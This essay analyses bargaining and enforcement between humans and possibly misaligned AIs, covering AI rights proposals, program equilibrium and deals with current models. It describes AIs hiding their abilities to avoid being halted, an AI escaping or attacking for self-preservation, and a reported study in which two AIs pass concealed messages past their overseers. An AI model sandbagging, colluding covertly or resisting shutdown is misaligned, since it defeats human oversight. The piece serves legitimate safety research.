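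In Mohseni's worked example, a partly aligned AI at first increases this waste. He let capability rise from 2 to 100 and checked a grid of later situations that differed in the AI's independence and bargaining power.

| Alignment | Later situations in which humans halt at both sides' expense |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

At an alignment of 0.8, the early AI already leaves all the resources to humans, who therefore have more to lose by letting it become stronger. The percentages depend on the numbers he chose, but the mechanism is plausible because people who are doing well under today's AI have more reason to fear a change in how resources are divided.

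Humans also need to know when to call a halt. Suppose they stop any AI they find to be highly capable. Suppose also that such an AI values continuing at 100, loses 10 by hiding its abilities, and has a 50% chance of being caught if it hides them. Hiding is then worth 40 on average, while honesty is worth nothing. Mohseni's Proposition 6 shows that if highly capable AIs are not too common, both aligned and misaligned ones will hide their abilities. This is a problem for Goldstein's hope of better measurement, because a rule that depends on measurements gives AIs a reason to distort them.

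Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI while humans can still halt it. The terms of any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might be able to outthink whoever was supposed to enforce them.

### Contracts and property for AIs

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete it, retrain it, take whatever it earns and break any promise made to it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this law would push humans and a capable, misaligned AI into conflict. They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with the human payoff first in each cell.

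| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish an AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A peace treaty would not help either, since no court would be left to hear the loser's complaint. Humans could grant AIs a right not to be switched off, but they would have to give something up every time they respected it, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it.

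Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but an attack ends all future exchanges. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

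This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But it can also limit the total value of trade. If each exchange has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, each side can expect a total payoff of 3,000, which is less than attacking yields. With their numbers, trade yields more only if that chance is below one in 1,667. Larger exchanges would make this condition easier to meet, and a developer's plan to replace its model within months would make it harder.

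Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore also value AI rights as a signal of what humans intend to do.

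Evidence about people supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to think commerce can calm a conflict, but in neither case was one group about to become able to overpower the other and do without its trade.

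Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for an AI that needs nothing from humans and risks nothing by attacking them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, and cite Smith's argument from comparative advantage. Like Smith, they make an exception for energy, because an AI short of it would have a reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Contracts and property could also help an AI to become that powerful. It might trade peacefully, save its earnings, and attack once it was strong enough. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it would have to open its records to regulators. Courts would base fines on how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet.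 Salib and Goldstein would also withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement.

As with the A-corp, property gives an AI something to lose. But the AI will pay a fine only while defying the court would be worse for it. Salib and Goldstein reply that human power can grow too. Humans could build an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Either would give humans more leverage but, like any threat, would also give AIs a reason to disarm humans first.

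They conclude that where rights make any difference, rights will probably reduce the danger, because conflict is practically certain without them. This conclusion depends heavily on that premise. If developers could keep a misaligned AI under control for years without giving it rights, letting it own property would add a new risk.

### Law without shared values

Hanson hopes for a law that all parties accept, which would not require them to share values. Under such a law, according to Mohseni's summary of Hanson's view, humans could live on retirement income from what they own.

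Property rights can protect people who no longer work. Some retired people own a great deal, and younger workers could easily overpower them. But the workers mostly leave retirees' savings alone, partly because the same law protects their own. AIs that relied on property rights in dealing with one another might also hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans.

However, law can protect some owners and not others. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and resident non-citizens usually keep their contract and property rights although they cannot vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose their business. They also describe a counterexample, the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after rich merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. This damaged Portugal's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to deal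 with Portuguese ones. But the Inquisition was largely independent of the king, and it gained from the seizures even as the country lost. If humans owned something that AIs policing property rights wanted, those AIs could likewise gain from seizing it even if the wider economy lost.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that is already aligned with human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation among people with different goals. On this view, developers should bring many AIs into this existing framework rather than try to build one supreme AI with perfect values. Each AI would be a small player with a reason to uphold the shared rules, because they would let it use the others' abilities.

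The chapter takes the United States Constitution as a model because it limits officials' powers and sets institutions against one another. The chapter adds that the mere prospect of one AI taking over could start a war, because anyone who expected to lose would have a reason to strike first.

A balance of power among AIs is the best answer so far to the question of enforcement, because AIs would police one another and no single enforcer would need to be stronger than all the rest. But such a balance doesn't necessarily protect those outside it. The framers of the US Constitution balanced the states and the branches of government against one another and left slavery in place. AIs could likewise keep a fair peace among themselves while agreeing to take what humans own. The claim that civilisation increasingly favours voluntary cooperation also has to account for the role of conquest in creating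 large societies.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might be able to keep promises without a court to enforce them. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. In his one-round game, two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move.

In the farmers' game, the simplest cooperative program helps if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. If both farmers submit it, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program refuses and A gets at most 0, so A has no reason to switch. B can punish a refusal without meeting A again, because B's program has already reacted to it.

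This program is fragile. If one farmer's copy contains an extra space, neither program cooperates, even though both farmers wanted to. Equally cooperative programs written by two developers in different programming languages would also fail to cooperate.

Later researchers fixed this by making programs respond to what the other program does rather than how its text looks. One version helps if it can prove that the other program will help it. Two such programs help each other rather than waiting forever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof that both help existed, each program would find it and help, so the statement "both help" would be true. The programs can prove this about themselves. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Each program therefore finds a proof that both help, and helps.

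Another solution uses simulation. Suppose a program helps outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After about 20 steps on average, one of the simulated programs helps outright, and the rest copy it, so both original programs help. A program that always refuses gets help from this program only 5% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.15 instead of the 2 that each program earns when both help.

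Neither repair ensures a fair deal, because lopsided arrangements are possible here, as they are in the repeated game. A could submit a program that helps only two times in five, and only if B's program always helps. B would still do better to accept than to get nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first and make sure the other knows it has.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes this kind of manoeuvring. Its agents can make partial commitments early and delay choosing a final program until they have learned more. They can also open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments, and an agent that has closed its channel cannot concede to a demand it has not seen.

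All of this assumes that agents can tell what other agents will do, which is difficult with neural networks. Engineers do not write an AI model's plans into its code. As Goldstein notes, the plans emerge from training, and the model may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Two agents can easily check whether their files are identical, but they cannot read from those files what either will do. Proofs about how a large model will behave are therefore a long way off. Simulation is more practical because it requires only running the other agent, but it would fail if that agent could tell a simulation from a real interaction.

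For now, program equilibrium suits exact copies best. Copies with the same weights, instructions and memories could use even Tennenholtz's simplest program. Humans have no code to submit, so they cannot take part on equal terms. Humans may also be unable to follow what AIs tell each other. The Foresight Institute describes a study in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but let it talk about the weather. The AI hid the news in a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out what it meant.

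Even when code carries out an agent's commitments automatically, somebody has to guarantee that the program the agent shows is the one that will run, and that nobody can replace it afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions using a server that both sides trust. Two equally strong AIs might prevent tampering with such a server by watching each other. If humans ran it and one of the AIs could seize it, the guarantee would depend on how well the humans could defend the server.

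### Deals struck while humans are stronger

Developers could also make deals with the AIs they have now. Suppose an AI has a goal that its developer does not know about. Escaping to pursue that goal would be worth 1,000 to the AI, and an attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the attempt has an expected value of 50. The developer offers computing time worth 100 if the AI reveals the goal and gives up any chance of escape. The AI does better by accepting if it thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to provide the computing time.

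An AI has little reason to be confident that a developer will pay what it offers. Salib and Goldstein point out that owners can break their promises to AIs at will, and no AI can sue. Developers also test models with invented situations, so the offer might be part of a test. Anthropic has made a similar promise, to preserve its models' weights, but keeping it costs little and the company could reverse it. A developer's offer would be easier to believe if it first gave the payment to an independent trustee with a legal duty to deliver it.

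Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before the AIs become dangerous, partly to show that humans mean to keep trading with them. Paying a weak AI would show this because humans could force it to work instead. In response to the worry that such rights would be hard to take back, Salib and Goldstein predict that people would override them after an attempted AI takeover. That prediction may reassure humans, but it also gives AIs reason to think the rights would last only as long as humans feel safe.

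Whether a deal between humans and an AI can be enforced depends heavily on who delivers first. If the AI delivers first and humans pay later, human courts and trustees can enforce the deal, provided humans are still in charge when the payment is due. If humans give up control first in return for a lasting income, they need someone who can make the AI pay after it has become stronger than they are. Mohseni concludes that the enforcer would then have to be either another AI, whose own care for humans would matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.
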